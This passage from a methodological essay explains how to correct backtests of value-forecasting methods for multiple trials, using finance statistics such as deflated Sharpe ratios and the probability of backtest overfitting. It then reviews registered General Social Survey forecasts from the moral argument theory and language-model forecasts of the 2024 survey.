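White's own version uses a **bootstrap**, which creates artificial records by drawing periods from the real one with replacement. It draws runs of neighboring periods to preserve any dependence between them, and subtracts each method's real mean gain so that any gain in the artificial records comes from chance. Perumal and Flint, in *Systematic testing of systematic trading strategies*, found that White's test and a permutation test removed the bias from searching through simulated trading strategies better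 than the other methods they compared.

With eight transitions, the bootstrap can be badly wrong. White proves only that the p-values become correct as the number of periods grows, and assumes that the process behind the data doesn't change. Eight draws with replacement include only about five different transitions on average, and drawing runs of two leaves about four runs per record. For method A alone, drawing one transition at a time, the bootstrap gives a p-value of 0.0017. That is about one-eighteenth of the sign-flip result, and lower than the sign-flip test could give even for a perfect record. A tester who multiplied it by ten to correct for trying ten methods would still declare the best one significant. For a record this short, the sign-flip version is safer, as long as gains at different transitions are roughly independent.

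These tests also require the gains of every method tried. White notes that anyone who wants to account for other people's searches needs their results. This is another reason for teams to publish the file of all their gains.

### How a shared record wears out

On a public leaderboard, teams can learn something from earlier scores about what works on that particular historical record. After enough rounds, the leading methods may fit chance features of the record, even if each team ran only a few trials.

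In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the effect on pure noise. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes and random labels, so no method could truly exceed 50% accuracy, and set half the examples aside as a test set. A simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both halves, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the test set, solely because the analyst had already used that set to check which attributes to keep.

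Their remedy is a **reusable holdout**. A program controls the analyst's access to the test set and compares a method's training score with its test score. If the scores are close, the program only confirms this. If they differ, it reveals the test score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget of such answers. In the experiment with random labels, this prevented the overfitting.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a scoring method for machine-learning competitions. The method, also called the **Ladder**, releases a new score only if it clearly beats the team's previous best, which in the practical version means by more than one standard error. Otherwise the team sees its old score again. This keeps teams from acting on small accidental differences. Blum and Hardt suggest the method may also explain why repeated use of a test set sometimes does little damage, as in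 the Kaggle competitions described earlier. Teams that check only whether they have clearly beaten their previous best already behave much as the Ladder would make them.

Neither remedy can rescue a record of eight transitions. With *k* submissions and *n* independent examples, the Ladder's worst-case error is of the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

on a scale from 0 to 1. For ten submissions and 4,000 examples, this is about 0.14 before an unspecified constant factor. For eight transitions it is 0.82, so the guarantee is practically empty. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can reduce the worst-case error below the order of √(log(k)/n). Sharing the record makes matters worse. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of data a Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten research groups would need about ten times as many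 transitions.

Another problem with testing against history is that the test set isn't secret. Kaggle can limit how often a team submits because only Kaggle has the answers. ProgressGym's century models are public, so a team can score a thousand configurations on its own computers and submit one. Limits on submissions would work only if an organizer kept part of the historical record private, such as unpublished survey questions.

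A limit also fails if the organizer makes exceptions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues found ten privately tested versions from Google, in addition to the 27 from Meta mentioned earlier, and none from academic laboratories.

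To test how much a company could gain by submitting several versions of a model and publishing only the best score, researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models to a leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the difference, and a company that published only the higher score would have gained places by luck alone. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That difference may reflect real quality as well as luck.

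The study is less clear about the benefit of testing many versions. It reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another, although both figures refer to the same simulation. Several of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on either point.

Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score permanently and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. Publishing every score would help a historical leaderboard more, because readers could count the trials submitted to it, though not those that teams run without submitting.

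### How high the hurdle should be

Harvey and Liu argue that finance needs much stricter tests of significance because so many people have searched the same data. They cite at least 316 published factors that supposedly explain stock returns, and thousands more may have gone unpublished. A strategy with 20 years of monthly returns and an annual volatility of 10% needs an average return of 4.4% a year to be significant in a single test. If it is one of 300 strategies tested, it needs 7.4% under the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction and 8.4% under Bonferroni.

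The **t-ratio** is the performance ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of observations. Its hurdle rises from about 2.0 for a single test to between 3.3 and 3.8 after correcting for multiple tests. The eight gains have a t-ratio of 2.46, which would clear only the single-test hurdle. These hurdles are for 240 months of data, and the hurdles for eight observations should be higher.

The correction affects weak results most. Harvey and Liu convert each corrected p-value back into the Sharpe ratio that would have produced it in a single test. If researchers had run 50 independent trials, a strategy of buying shares with high earnings relative to their price would lose half its Sharpe ratio of 0.43. A stronger strategy with a ratio of 0.78 would lose only 8%. The common practice of halving every ratio therefore cuts weak results too little and strong ones too much.

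Harvey concludes from this that most empirical research in finance is "likely false", as quoted in the Irish Times' *Caveat investor*. Bailey and López de Prado cite a re-examination of 452 published patterns in stock returns, in which 65% failed an ordinary single test and 82% failed a stricter one. They acknowledge that some people in finance think the concern is overblown, but argue that the poor performance of published strategies on new data shows otherwise.

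The main objection to strict corrections is that they discard real effects. This is a serious problem for historical backtests because most methods with real but moderate skill would fail. With a single trial and eight transitions, a method with a true performance ratio of 0.87 has a 70% chance of passing. If it is one of ten trials under a Bonferroni correction, it has to win at every transition, and its chance of passing falls to 18%. For a ratio of 0.5, the chance falls from 34% to 5%. To have an 80% chance of passing under this correction, a method would need a true ratio of about 1.9, which means beating the baseline at 97% of transitions.

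López de Prado and Lewis accept a higher risk of missing real discoveries because a false discovery loses investors' money, while a missed one only loses an opportunity. The same reasoning mostly applies to alignment. A team can retest a rejected method when new surveys arrive, but if developers adopt a worthless method, it could pull many AI systems toward values nobody holds. Still, a tester who reports that a method failed should also report the test's power.

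A more lenient correction would bring the false discoveries back. Teams can do better by running fewer trials on the real record. They can compare ten methods on simulated histories, choose one, and name it in the plan as the primary method. Or they can average the forecasts of all ten and test only the average. Guidelines for clinical trials similarly recommend that researchers choose a single primary outcome before they begin. The team can still score the other nine methods afterwards, provided it labels those results exploratory and doesn't promote one of them if the primary method fails.

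## Discounting the best score for the search that found it

A corrected p-value measures how surprising the winning score would be if none of the methods had any skill. Finance researchers also estimate the best score that the search alone would produce, and check whether the winning score exceeds it.

### The performance ratio and the luckiest of N trials

The performance ratio, the mean gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains, is about 0.87 in the eight-gain example. Investors usually convert its counterpart, the Sharpe ratio, to an annual figure, but here the ratio is always per transition.

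William Gosset proposed the statistic now called the Sharpe ratio in 1908 to test whether a mean is zero, according to documentation from the R Project. It is the t-ratio divided by √n, so statisticians know exactly how it behaves in small samples if the gains are normally distributed.

A method with no skill rarely has a ratio of exactly zero. Over *n* transitions its ratio varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.38 for eight. The best of several such methods will usually be well above zero. Bailey and colleagues approximate the expected maximum of *N* independent draws from a standard normal distribution as

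E_N ≈ (1 − γ) · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *p*, γ ≈ 0.577 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, and e ≈ 2.718. For ten trials, this gives

0.423 × 1.28 + 0.577 × 1.79 ≈ 1.57

For 100 trials it gives 2.53. Multiplying these by 0.38 gives performance ratios of 0.60 and 0.96. So a team that tries 100 worthless methods on eight transitions should expect the best one to look better than the method in the example.

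### The probabilistic and deflated Sharpe ratios

The **probabilistic Sharpe ratio**, from Bailey and López de Prado's *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, expresses how confident a tester can be that the true ratio exceeds some benchmark SR₀:

PSR(SR₀) = Φ( (SR − SR₀) · √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃ · SR + (γ₄ − 1)/4 · SR²) )

- **SR** is the observed ratio and **T** the number of observations.
- **Φ** is the cumulative standard normal distribution, which turns a distance in standard errors into a probability.
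- **γ₃** is the skewness of the gains. It is zero for a symmetric distribution and negative if large losses are more common than large gains.
- **γ₄** is the kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are. It is 3 for a normal distribution.

The **deflated Sharpe ratio** uses the same formula but sets the benchmark to the ratio that the best of *N* worthless trials would be expected to reach:

SR₀ = √V · E_N

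*Online tools for demonstration of backtest overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2015) defines *V* as the variance of the estimated ratios across all trials and *N* as the number of independent trials.

We assume that the eight gains have no skew and normal tails, so the square root in the denominator is √(1 + 0.87²/2) ≈ 1.17. We also assume a spread between trials of √V = 1/√7.

| Trials | Benchmark SR₀ | Distance in standard errors | Confidence |
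|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.96 | 0.975 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.96 | −0.20 | 0.42 |

The method clears the usual confidence hurdle of 0.95 with one trial but falls far short with ten. *Backtesting and Validation* recommends reporting the difference between the two confidences, about 0.24 here, as the effect of the search. In its demonstration, the best of 200 worthless strategies has a confidence of 0.988 against a benchmark of zero and 0.493 against the deflated benchmark.

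The chance that a method is good depends partly on how many of the methods people try are good, so a confidence of 0.975 doesn't mean a 97.5% chance. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 methods have a true ratio of 0.87 and the rest have no skill. If testers try each method once at the 5% level, about 70 of the good methods pass, because the power is 70%, and so do about 45 of the 900 with no skill. About 39% of the methods that pass therefore have no skill. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026), in *Sharpe Ratio Inference*, list this misreading of p-values among five common mistakes in the use of the Sharpe ratio.

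### How extra trials can lower the hurdle

The deflated ratio has a weakness when testers estimate V from their own trials. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, shows that adding mediocre trials can lower the benchmark. A trial with an average score increases *N*, which raises E_N slightly, but it also reduces the spread between trials, which has a larger effect on the benchmark.

Suppose the ten trials in the example have a measured spread of 0.38, and the team then adds ten more whose ratios all equal the average. E_N rises from 1.57 to 1.90, but the spread falls by 31%, to 0.26. The benchmark therefore drops from 0.60 to 0.49 and the confidence rises from 0.73 to 0.80, even though the team has run twice as many trials and found nothing better.

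Gençay's remedy is to fix a minimum value for V in advance. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) avoids the problem by using the theoretical variance of a single Sharpe ratio instead of the observed spread. For a historical backtest, 1/√7 is a sensible minimum for the spread, because eight transitions produce at least that much variation by chance even if all the methods are equally good. Similarity between trials should reduce *N*, as in the corrections for related trials, but should not also reduce the spread.

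The number of independent trials matters a great deal. In Gençay's experiments, where language models searched for trading strategies, a hundred trials amounted to only six to eight independent ones. If the same were true of a hundred alignment trials, the benchmark would fall from 0.96 to about 0.52, and the confidence would rise from 0.42 to 0.78.

When those experiments applied a stricter hurdle, the program reported in 36 of 37 searches that it had found nothing it could certify. Without the hurdle, it reported a winning strategy in all 16 searches. In every group of searches, the confidence interval for performance on later data included zero, so the extra strategies reported without the hurdle had no demonstrated value.

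### The 2026 revision and an exact check

López de Prado and colleagues' revision allows for returns that are skewed, heavy-tailed and correlated over time. It also appears to change the deflated ratio's denominator. According to skills.sh's *Sharpe Ratio Non-IID Corrections*, a third-party implementation of the March 2026 version, the benchmark is still the expected maximum, but the formula now divides by the standard deviation of that maximum. The 2014 formula divides by the standard error of one method's ratio.

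The best of many lucky scores varies less than a single score. In the eight-gain example, the divisor falls from 0.44 to 0.22 with ten trials and to 0.16 with a hundred. The smaller divisor moves the confidence further from 0.5 in both cases.

With so few gains, a tester can also use an exact calculation instead of the approximations. If gains are normal and a method has no skill, its t-ratio follows Student's distribution with seven degrees of freedom. The chance that one such method stays below the observed 2.46 is 0.978, so the chance that ten independent ones all do is 0.978¹⁰ ≈ 0.80.

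| Calculation | 10 trials | 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Deflated Sharpe ratio, 2014 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Deflated Sharpe ratio, 2026 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Student's distribution | 0.80 | 0.11 |

All three reject the method at the 0.95 level, but they differ too much for the second decimal place to be reliable. They differ partly because Student's distribution has heavier tails than the normal distribution, so extreme results occur by chance more often than the large-sample formulas imply. The expected best ratio of ten worthless methods is about 0.65 by this calculation, compared with 0.60 by the formula.

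### Estimating how good the winner really is

A developer who wants to use the winning method needs an estimate of its true ratio. The simplest estimate subtracts the expected maximum, which leaves 0.87 − 0.60 = 0.27 after ten trials. Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, compared this with eight other estimates on simulated strategies. The one that did best across many realistic settings was the **James–Stein estimator**, which pulls the winner's ratio toward the average of all the trials:

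estimate = m + k · (SR − m), where k = max(0, 1 − (N − 2) · v / D)

Here *m* is the mean of the *N* observed ratios, *v* is the variance that chance alone produces in one ratio, and *D* is the sum of the ratios' squared distances from *m*. If chance can explain most of the differences between the trials, *k* is small and the winner's estimate is close to *m*.

Suppose ten trials have a mean ratio of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.45, so D is 9 × 0.45² ≈ 1.82. Pav's approximation, v = 1/n = 0.125, gives *k* = 0.45 and shrinks the winner's ratio from 0.87 to 0.50. But the approximation is meant for hundreds of daily returns. For eight normally distributed gains with no skill, the exact variance is 0.175, which reduces *k* to 0.23 and the estimate to 0.35. A tester can use this estimator only if they have kept the ratios of the losing trials.

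### How many trials eight transitions can bear

Bailey and colleagues turn the expected maximum into a **minimum backtest length**, the amount of data needed to keep luck's expected best score below a chosen level. For annual Sharpe ratios, the length in years is about

(E_N / SR*)²

where SR* is the chosen level. With five years of data, a researcher can try at most 45 independent strategies before the best worthless one is expected to reach an annual ratio of 1. With two years, the limit is about seven.

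Because the spread is 1/√(n − 1) for n transitions, keeping the best score expected from luck alone below SR* requires 1 + (E_N / SR*)² transitions. A team that tries ten methods needs 11 transitions to keep that score below 0.5.

Nobody can extend the historical record, so it is more useful to fix it at eight transitions and calculate the number of trials. The table shows approximately how many independent, worthless methods a team can try before their expected best ratio exceeds each value listed.

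| Performance ratio | Trials by the large-sample formula | Trials by Student's distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 24 | 15 |
| 0.87 | 52 | 24 |
| 1.0 | 139 | 41 |

The large-sample formula is reasonable for a few trials but much too generous for larger searches. A team that tries every combination of three learning rates, two prompts and four cut-off rules runs 24 trials, the most that Student's distribution allows for the ratio in the example.

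Staying under these limits does not make a result significant. The best score from luck alone exceeds its expected value in nearly half of all searches, and Bailey and colleagues describe their minimum length as necessary but not sufficient. The Bonferroni limit of twelve trials is stricter because it keeps the chance of any false discovery below 5%. The table is mainly useful for rejecting results without further calculation, such as a ratio of 0.7 on eight transitions after dozens of independent trials.

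### The probability of backtest overfitting

All the measures so far need a count of the trials. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) describes a measure that doesn't need this count. The **probability of backtest overfitting**, or PBO, is the chance that the method that wins on one half of the record ranks below the median on the other half.

They estimate it with an algorithm called **combinatorially symmetric cross-validation**:

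1. Put the gains in a table with one row per transition and one column per trial.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, keeping neighboring rows together.
3. Choose half of the blocks as the selection half. The other blocks are the test half.
4. Find the trial with the best score on the selection half.
5. Rank that trial among all *N* trials on the test half, with 1 for the worst, and divide its rank by N + 1. Call the result ω.
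6. Calculate ln(ω / (1 − ω)), which is negative if the trial ranks below the median.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for every possible choice of blocks. The PBO is the share of splits with a negative result.

The algorithm only rearranges gains that have already been computed. If these come from a walk-forward test, no method trains on centuries later than the one it is tested on, although the algorithm ignores time order when it chooses between methods.

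With 16 blocks there are 12,870 splits. Using eight transitions as the blocks gives 8! / (4! · 4!) = 70. A PBO near zero means the winner on one half usually stays near the top on the other. On pure noise the PBO is about 0.5 on average, since the winner is as likely to land below the median as above it. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting anything above 0.05, so the winner can land below the median in at most three of the 70 splits.

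This threshold is hard to meet even with much more data. *Backtesting and Validation* simulates 200 strategies over 240 months. The PBO is 0.60 when all of them are worthless and 0.21 when ten have a real advantage, so even a search that includes good strategies fails the test.

For example, methods A and C from the comparison of maxima had total gains of 20 and 12 over eight transitions. With total gain as the score, A wins both halves in 26 of the 70 splits. In 40 splits, the winner on the selection half loses on the test half, and the other four contain ties. The PBO is 40/70, or 0.57, which looks worse than choosing at random.

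The two halves of each split are linked, because every transition that helps a method in one half is missing from the other. In their paper on financial charlatanism, Bailey and colleagues prove for an extreme case that if two strategies have the same average over the whole record and the same volatility in both halves, whichever is ahead in one half must be behind in the other. If methods A and C had equal totals, the PBO would be 1, apart from ties, however good both were.

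The 70 splits also form 35 mirror-image pairs, in which the selection and test halves swap places. With two methods, both splits in a pair always give the same result. All the splits reuse the same eight rows, which are only enough for one selection half and one test half without overlap. Bailey and colleagues estimate the error of a PBO as if the splits were independent, which would give a standard error of about 0.06 for 70 splits. With eight transitions, the real uncertainty is far larger.

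The PBO also doesn't compare methods with the no-change baseline. Ten excellent methods of equal quality would have a PBO of around 0.5, because nothing distinguishes the winner from the others. If one method always lost to the baseline, but by less than its competitors did, the PBO would be zero. For a test of changing values, the PBO can at most show whether the choice among methods was stable. It would be better suited to frequent polls over several decades than to nine centuries of history.

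### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

Skewness and kurtosis are the hardest inputs to supply. The eight gains have a sample skewness of −0.46 and a kurtosis of 1.8, but these are weak evidence about the distribution the gains came from. A sample of eight can't have a skewness beyond ±2.27 or a kurtosis above 6.14, whatever distribution it came from. The hedge fund in skills.sh's example has a skewness of −2.45 and a kurtosis of 10.2 over 24 months, which no sample of eight could match. If the gains came from a distribution like that, the confidence would fall from 0.975 to 0.85 for a single trial and from 0.73 to 0.63 for ten trials.

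Correlation between neighboring transitions is just as difficult. In the 2026 formulas, a correlation of ρ multiplies the variance of a worthless method's ratio by (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), so a ρ of 0.3 raises the standard deviation by 36%. The eight gains give an estimate of −0.13 with a standard error of roughly 0.35, which can't rule out a correlation of 0.3. The newer *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) covers returns that alternate between calm and turbulent periods. But its results are asymptotic, so they describe long series, and eight transitions are too few to identify such periods anyway.

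Unlike returns, cosine similarity can't exceed 1. Where the baseline scores 0.98, no method can gain more than 0.02, but a bad forecast can lose much more, so gains tend to be negatively skewed. The cap also limits the performance ratio of a perfect method. Suppose the baseline leaves room for gains of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.20. A perfect forecast would achieve all of them, but its ratio would be only 1.30, because history changed more in some centuries than in others. A method whose gains average 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.0002 would have a ratio of 5.

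In finance, the second result could be valuable because an investor can borrow money to turn a small, steady profit into a large one, but there is no equivalent way to enlarge a small gain in a forecast. The tester should therefore always report the mean gain beside the ratio and decide in advance how small a gain is too small to matter.

Alignment testing also has no market return or safe investment to subtract, and a method's ratio can be high against one baseline and negative against another. The tester should therefore calculate the ratio for every baseline in the plan.

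Despite these problems, it still makes sense to compare the winner's score with the best score expected from luck alone, and the rough limit on the number of trials still holds. Low confidence from the deflated ratio is a useful warning, but high confidence isn't enough to support a claim, because it depends on assumptions that eight gains are too few to test.

Simulated histories give a better benchmark. The tester generates, say, 10,000 random walks of nine snapshots, runs every recorded trial on each with the real scoring rule and baseline, and records the highest ratio from each walk. The average of these maxima replaces SR₀, and the share that reach 0.87 gives a p-value. This method accounts for the small sample, the limit on similarity and the resemblance between trials. The result still depends on how the tester simulates change, so the tester should also run the sign-flip test on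 the maximum, which uses the real gains. If the two disagree, the tester should report both and base the claim on the less favorable one.

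## Publishing forecasts before the survey results arrive

A **prospective test** scores a forecast that someone published before anyone knew the outcome. The results of a survey that hasn't taken place can't be in a language model's training data, so the tester doesn't need to estimate leakage. Nobody can choose issues because of how they turned out. Because the new result wasn't used to select the method, the tester also doesn't have to correct for earlier trials on the historical record.

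### What publishing in advance doesn't fix

Researchers should publish the forecast before the survey interviews begin, not just before the results come out. Months can pass in between, and other polls from that period may already show how opinion is changing.

Some selection is still possible. Surveys may drop some questions, and a team can publish many forecasts and later draw attention only to the ones that came true. Every forecast a team publishes therefore counts as a trial.

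The main drawback is the long wait for results. The General Social Survey, which has tracked American attitudes since 1972, normally takes place every two years, so eight transitions take 16 years. The 27 transitions needed to reliably detect a performance ratio of 0.5 would take 54 years.

Over short periods, values also change little compared with the noise. If 1,500 people answer a question in each of two survey waves and opinion is evenly divided, the measured change has a standard error of about 1.8 points from sampling alone, or 3.3 when squared. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) reports an average squared change across 63 moral opinions of 8.6 between 2016 and 2018, and 44.9 between 2010 and 2018. Sampling noise of this size would account for nearly 40% of the two-year figure but only 7% of the eight-year figure.

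### The moral argument theory

Strimling and his colleagues base their forecasts on a theory of why some opinions spread. Psychologists call arguments about harm, fairness and liberty *individualizing*, and arguments about loyalty, authority and purity *binding*. The theory assumes that individualizing arguments can persuade almost anyone, while binding arguments persuade only conservatives.

Supporters of same-sex marriage mostly appeal to fairness and liberty, and opponents to purity and authority. The supporters' arguments can therefore persuade both liberals and conservatives, while the opponents' can persuade only conservatives. This difference gives same-sex marriage an **argument advantage**, so support for it should grow.

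In the formal version, *l* and *c* are the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the advantaged opinion. The share of liberals in the population is *q*, so overall support is p = q·l + (1 − q)·c. In each period, a person hears an argument for someone else's opinion with probability *d*. If that opinion differs from her own, she adopts it with probability *s*. The exception is that a liberal abandons the advantaged opinion with the lower probability (1 − a)·s, where *a* is the size of the advantage. The changes per period are

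Δl = d·s · [(1 − l)·p − (1 − a)·l·(1 − p)]

Δc = d·s·q · (l − c)

Suppose half the population is liberal, both groups start at 50% support, a is 0.4 and d·s is 0.1. In the first period, support rises by one point among liberals and doesn't change among conservatives. In the second period, support among conservatives rises by 0.05 points, because they now hear the advantaged opinion slightly more often.

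Weighting the two equations by the size of each group gives the change in overall support:

Δp = d·s·q·a·l · (1 − p)

This is never negative, so the model can't produce a fall in support for an advantaged opinion. Strimling and his colleagues accept that political events can move opinion the other way, but expect such effects to be temporary.

The evidence on how individuals respond to arguments is less settled. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) tested the assumption on 375 people and nine issues and found support for it. Earlier experiments had mixed results, as *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges.

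To measure an argument advantage, the researchers ask people a moral question and show them a list of general arguments. Participants mark the arguments that support their own answer and those the other side would use. If 60% mark a fairness argument for one opinion and 20% mark it for the opposite opinion, the difference is 0.4. The argument advantage is the average difference over all the generally accepted arguments, and it can range from −1 to 1. People who disagree on an issue still give nearly the same ratings.

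The measure fits past American opinion well. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* (Eriksson, Vartanova et al., 2023) reports a correlation of 0.79 between argument advantage and opinion trends on 35 moral policies. For example, support for legal abortion whenever a woman wants it rose from 35% in 1978 to 52% in 2018, and support for removing books about homosexuality from libraries fell from 40% in 1974 to 14% in 2018.

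The outcomes may have leaked into this fit, because the researchers measured the arguments after most of these changes had happened. Once an opinion is popular, people may find it easier to think of fairness arguments for it. Strimling and his colleagues note that nobody has directly tested whether argument advantages stay the same over time.

### The forecast for the General Social Survey

The 2022 paper compares three forecasts. Each starts from an opinion's latest support *y* and adds a steady drift *c* for a period τ:

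logit(y at T + τ) = logit(y at T) + c·τ

The logit, log(y / (1 − y)), keeps every forecast between 0% and 100%. A total drift of 0.2 raises support from 50% to 55%, but from 90% to only 92%. The no-change baseline sets *c* to zero, and the trend forecast estimates it from the opinion's own past. The theory's forecast uses c = α + β·A, where *A* is the argument advantage, and estimates α and β from all the opinions together. Using all the opinions makes the forecast less sensitive to noise in any one opinion's history and allows forecasts for opinions with no history.

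Strimling and colleagues first ran a backtest with 2018 as the target. Then, before the next survey results came out, they used surveys up to 2018 to register forecasts for 102 opinions, extending to 2030. Their main criterion for success was a lower average squared error than that of the no-change baseline. The table gives these errors in squared percentage points.

| Forecast | No change | Past trend | Argument advantage | Reduction from no change |
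|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest, 2010 to 2018 | 44.9 | 27.8 | 19.9 | 56% |
| Backtest, 2012 to 2018 | 44.7 | 27.8 | 25.1 | 44% |
| Backtest, 2014 to 2018 | 22.9 | 18.3 | 15.5 | 32% |
| Backtest, 2016 to 2018 | 8.6 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 26% |
| Registered, 2018 to 2021 | 32.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 9% |
| Registered, without 14 items | 21.3 | 18.3 | 15.7 | 26% |

The pandemic delayed the 2020 survey, so interviews took place between December 2020 and May 2021. The researchers extended their forecasts from two years to three to match. The survey included 60 of the 102 opinions.

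The forecast met the registered criterion for success. Its squared error was 2.9 squared points lower than that of a forecast of no change, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 4.7. The typical miss fell from 5.7 to 5.4 points. The theory did no better than past trends on squared error, but it predicted the direction of change correctly for 68% of the opinions, compared with 60% for trends.

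Two events may have moved opinion suddenly: the protests after the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol. When the researchers removed 14 items on related subjects, such as police violence and free speech for racists, the theory got 76% of directions right and was clearly more accurate than the trend forecast. They state that they had not registered this analysis. In the published averages, the theory's error on the 14 removed items was about 76 squared points and the trend forecast's was about 70, so the researchers had removed items on which the theory was, as a group, less accurate. The 68% is therefore the better measure of the forecast's accuracy.

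Even that figure is easy to overrate. If the 60 items were independent, coin flips would do at least as well with a probability of about 0.003. But the researchers sorted the items into 21 themes. If each theme counts as one observation, a similar success rate is 14 out of 21, which has a p-value of 0.09. Chance is also a low baseline, because American opinion on many moral issues had moved in a liberal direction for decades. And all 60 items come from one transition, so the confidence interval doesn't account for differences between periods.

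### What the change of survey mode does to the score

Until 2018, interviewers mostly visited people at home. In 2021, the organizers invited people by mail to answer on the web, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%.

A change in how a survey collects answers can help or hurt a forecast even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose a survey moves from in-person interviews to the web, and people who answer on the web are three points more accepting of some practice than people who answer in person. The no-change baseline then misses by three points. A method that forecasts a two-point rise misses by one, so its squared error is 1 instead of 9 only because the survey collected answers differently.

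*Exploring Web and Face-to-face Sequential Data Collection Designs* (Wells, Christian and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in the 2022 survey that shows how large the effect can be. The organizers randomly offered people either a visit or a web questionnaire first. Among those who accepted the first offer, 30% of the results differed significantly between the two groups, and some differed by more than ten points. After the organizers offered the other option to people who hadn't responded, fewer than 4% of the results differed. Of all respondents, 46% answered on the web and 44% in person.

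*Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* compares answers given to an interviewer with answers given on the web, for 143 attitude questions from 2022 and 2024. In this comparison, the interview answers were closer to the 2016–2018 results on 70% of the questions. Part of the apparent change since 2018 may therefore come from the web questionnaire. But an answer closer to the old results isn't necessarily more accurate, because opinion may really have changed.

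NORC, which runs the survey, warns in *What's New in 2024* that changes seen in 2021, 2022 and 2024 may reflect new methods. The change from 2022 to 2024 is the easiest to interpret because the 2024 survey repeated the 2022 design.

Nobody appears to have scored the registered forecasts against the 2022 or 2024 survey. A Swedish policy brief from the Institute for Futures Studies, where the researchers work, reports only the 2021 results. The later scores matter because the researchers expected the theory to start predicting better than past trends in 2022. They published their forecasts and code, so anyone could calculate these scores.

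### A test in 94 societies

The 2025 paper tests the theory on 33 moral issues in 94 societies, using repeated international surveys that began in the 1980s. A total of 965 people in Greece and the United States rated the arguments, and the two countries' ratings were almost identical.

The researchers registered part of the analysis in advance. In one set of surveys, covering ten issues in 50 societies, the correlation between argument advantage and global change was 0.87. In another, covering 15 issues in 14 societies, it was 0.54 (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.83). Across all 33 issues, it was 0.63. Change was also faster in societies where people rely more on individualizing arguments, as the theory predicts (p = 0.029).

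The researchers registered their analysis before running it, but the survey results already existed, so this was not a prospective test. They also measured the arguments after the changes, so the same leak is possible here as in the American data.

The theory predicts the direction of change much better on issues with a large argument advantage. For three of the 33 issues, either the advantage or the change was zero to two decimal places. In the analysis of all the data, the theory got the direction right for 19 of the other 30, or 63%. It was right for 13 of the 15 among these with an advantage of at least 0.3 in either direction. But 11 of those 13 concern sex, marriage or gender roles, so those 11 may reflect one worldwide movement rather than separate successes.

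The clearest miss was on equal rights for legal immigrants. Individualizing arguments strongly favor equal rights, but support fell. Strimling and colleagues suggest that rising migration created practical concerns that the theory doesn't cover. Another miss was on parents beating their children, which became slightly more acceptable even though the arguments favored opposing it.

### Language models and the reversal of 2024

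In *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, Ghenis (2026) asked language models to forecast General Social Survey results. Each prompt described a question and listed past results by year.

An older OpenAI model, trained on text up to September 2021, was given figures up to 2010 and forecast the 2024 results for 16 questions. Its forecasts were off by 6.4 points on average, while repeating the 2010 figure was off by 9.2, so the model was 1.44 times as accurate. The study also reports that it was 2.2 times as accurate as time-series methods such as straight lines and exponential smoothing. The detailed results show that the model got the direction right for 14 of the 16 questions, although the summary gives 15.

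These results may include leakage, since the model's training text extended 11 years past 2010. The model doesn't seem to have used all of that later information. It forecast that 37% of respondents would say in 2024 that the government spends too little on racial issues, but 56% had already said so in 2018. A fairer baseline would still start from the last survey before the model's training cutoff.

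The cleaner test used GPT-4o, whose training text ended in October 2023, to forecast a survey that began in April 2024. Acceptance of same-sex relations had risen from 13% in 1990 to 62% in 2021. GPT-4o forecast 69% for 2024, with a 90% interval from 66% to 72%, but the result was 54.7%. The no-change baseline missed by about seven points, half as much as GPT-4o. GPT-4o also forecast 73% support for legalizing marijuana, and the result was 68.5%, again outside its interval.

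The prompt gave GPT-4o a date of 2021 and left out the 2022 survey, which was published before the model's cutoff. In that survey, acceptance had already stopped rising, at 61%. The test therefore shows how the model extended the trend from data through 2021, not how well it could have forecast with the latest evidence.

The test was also retrospective. The preprint dates from February 2026, after the 2024 results were available, and the study had no registered plan. The preprint describes the reversal as a finding made during the analysis.

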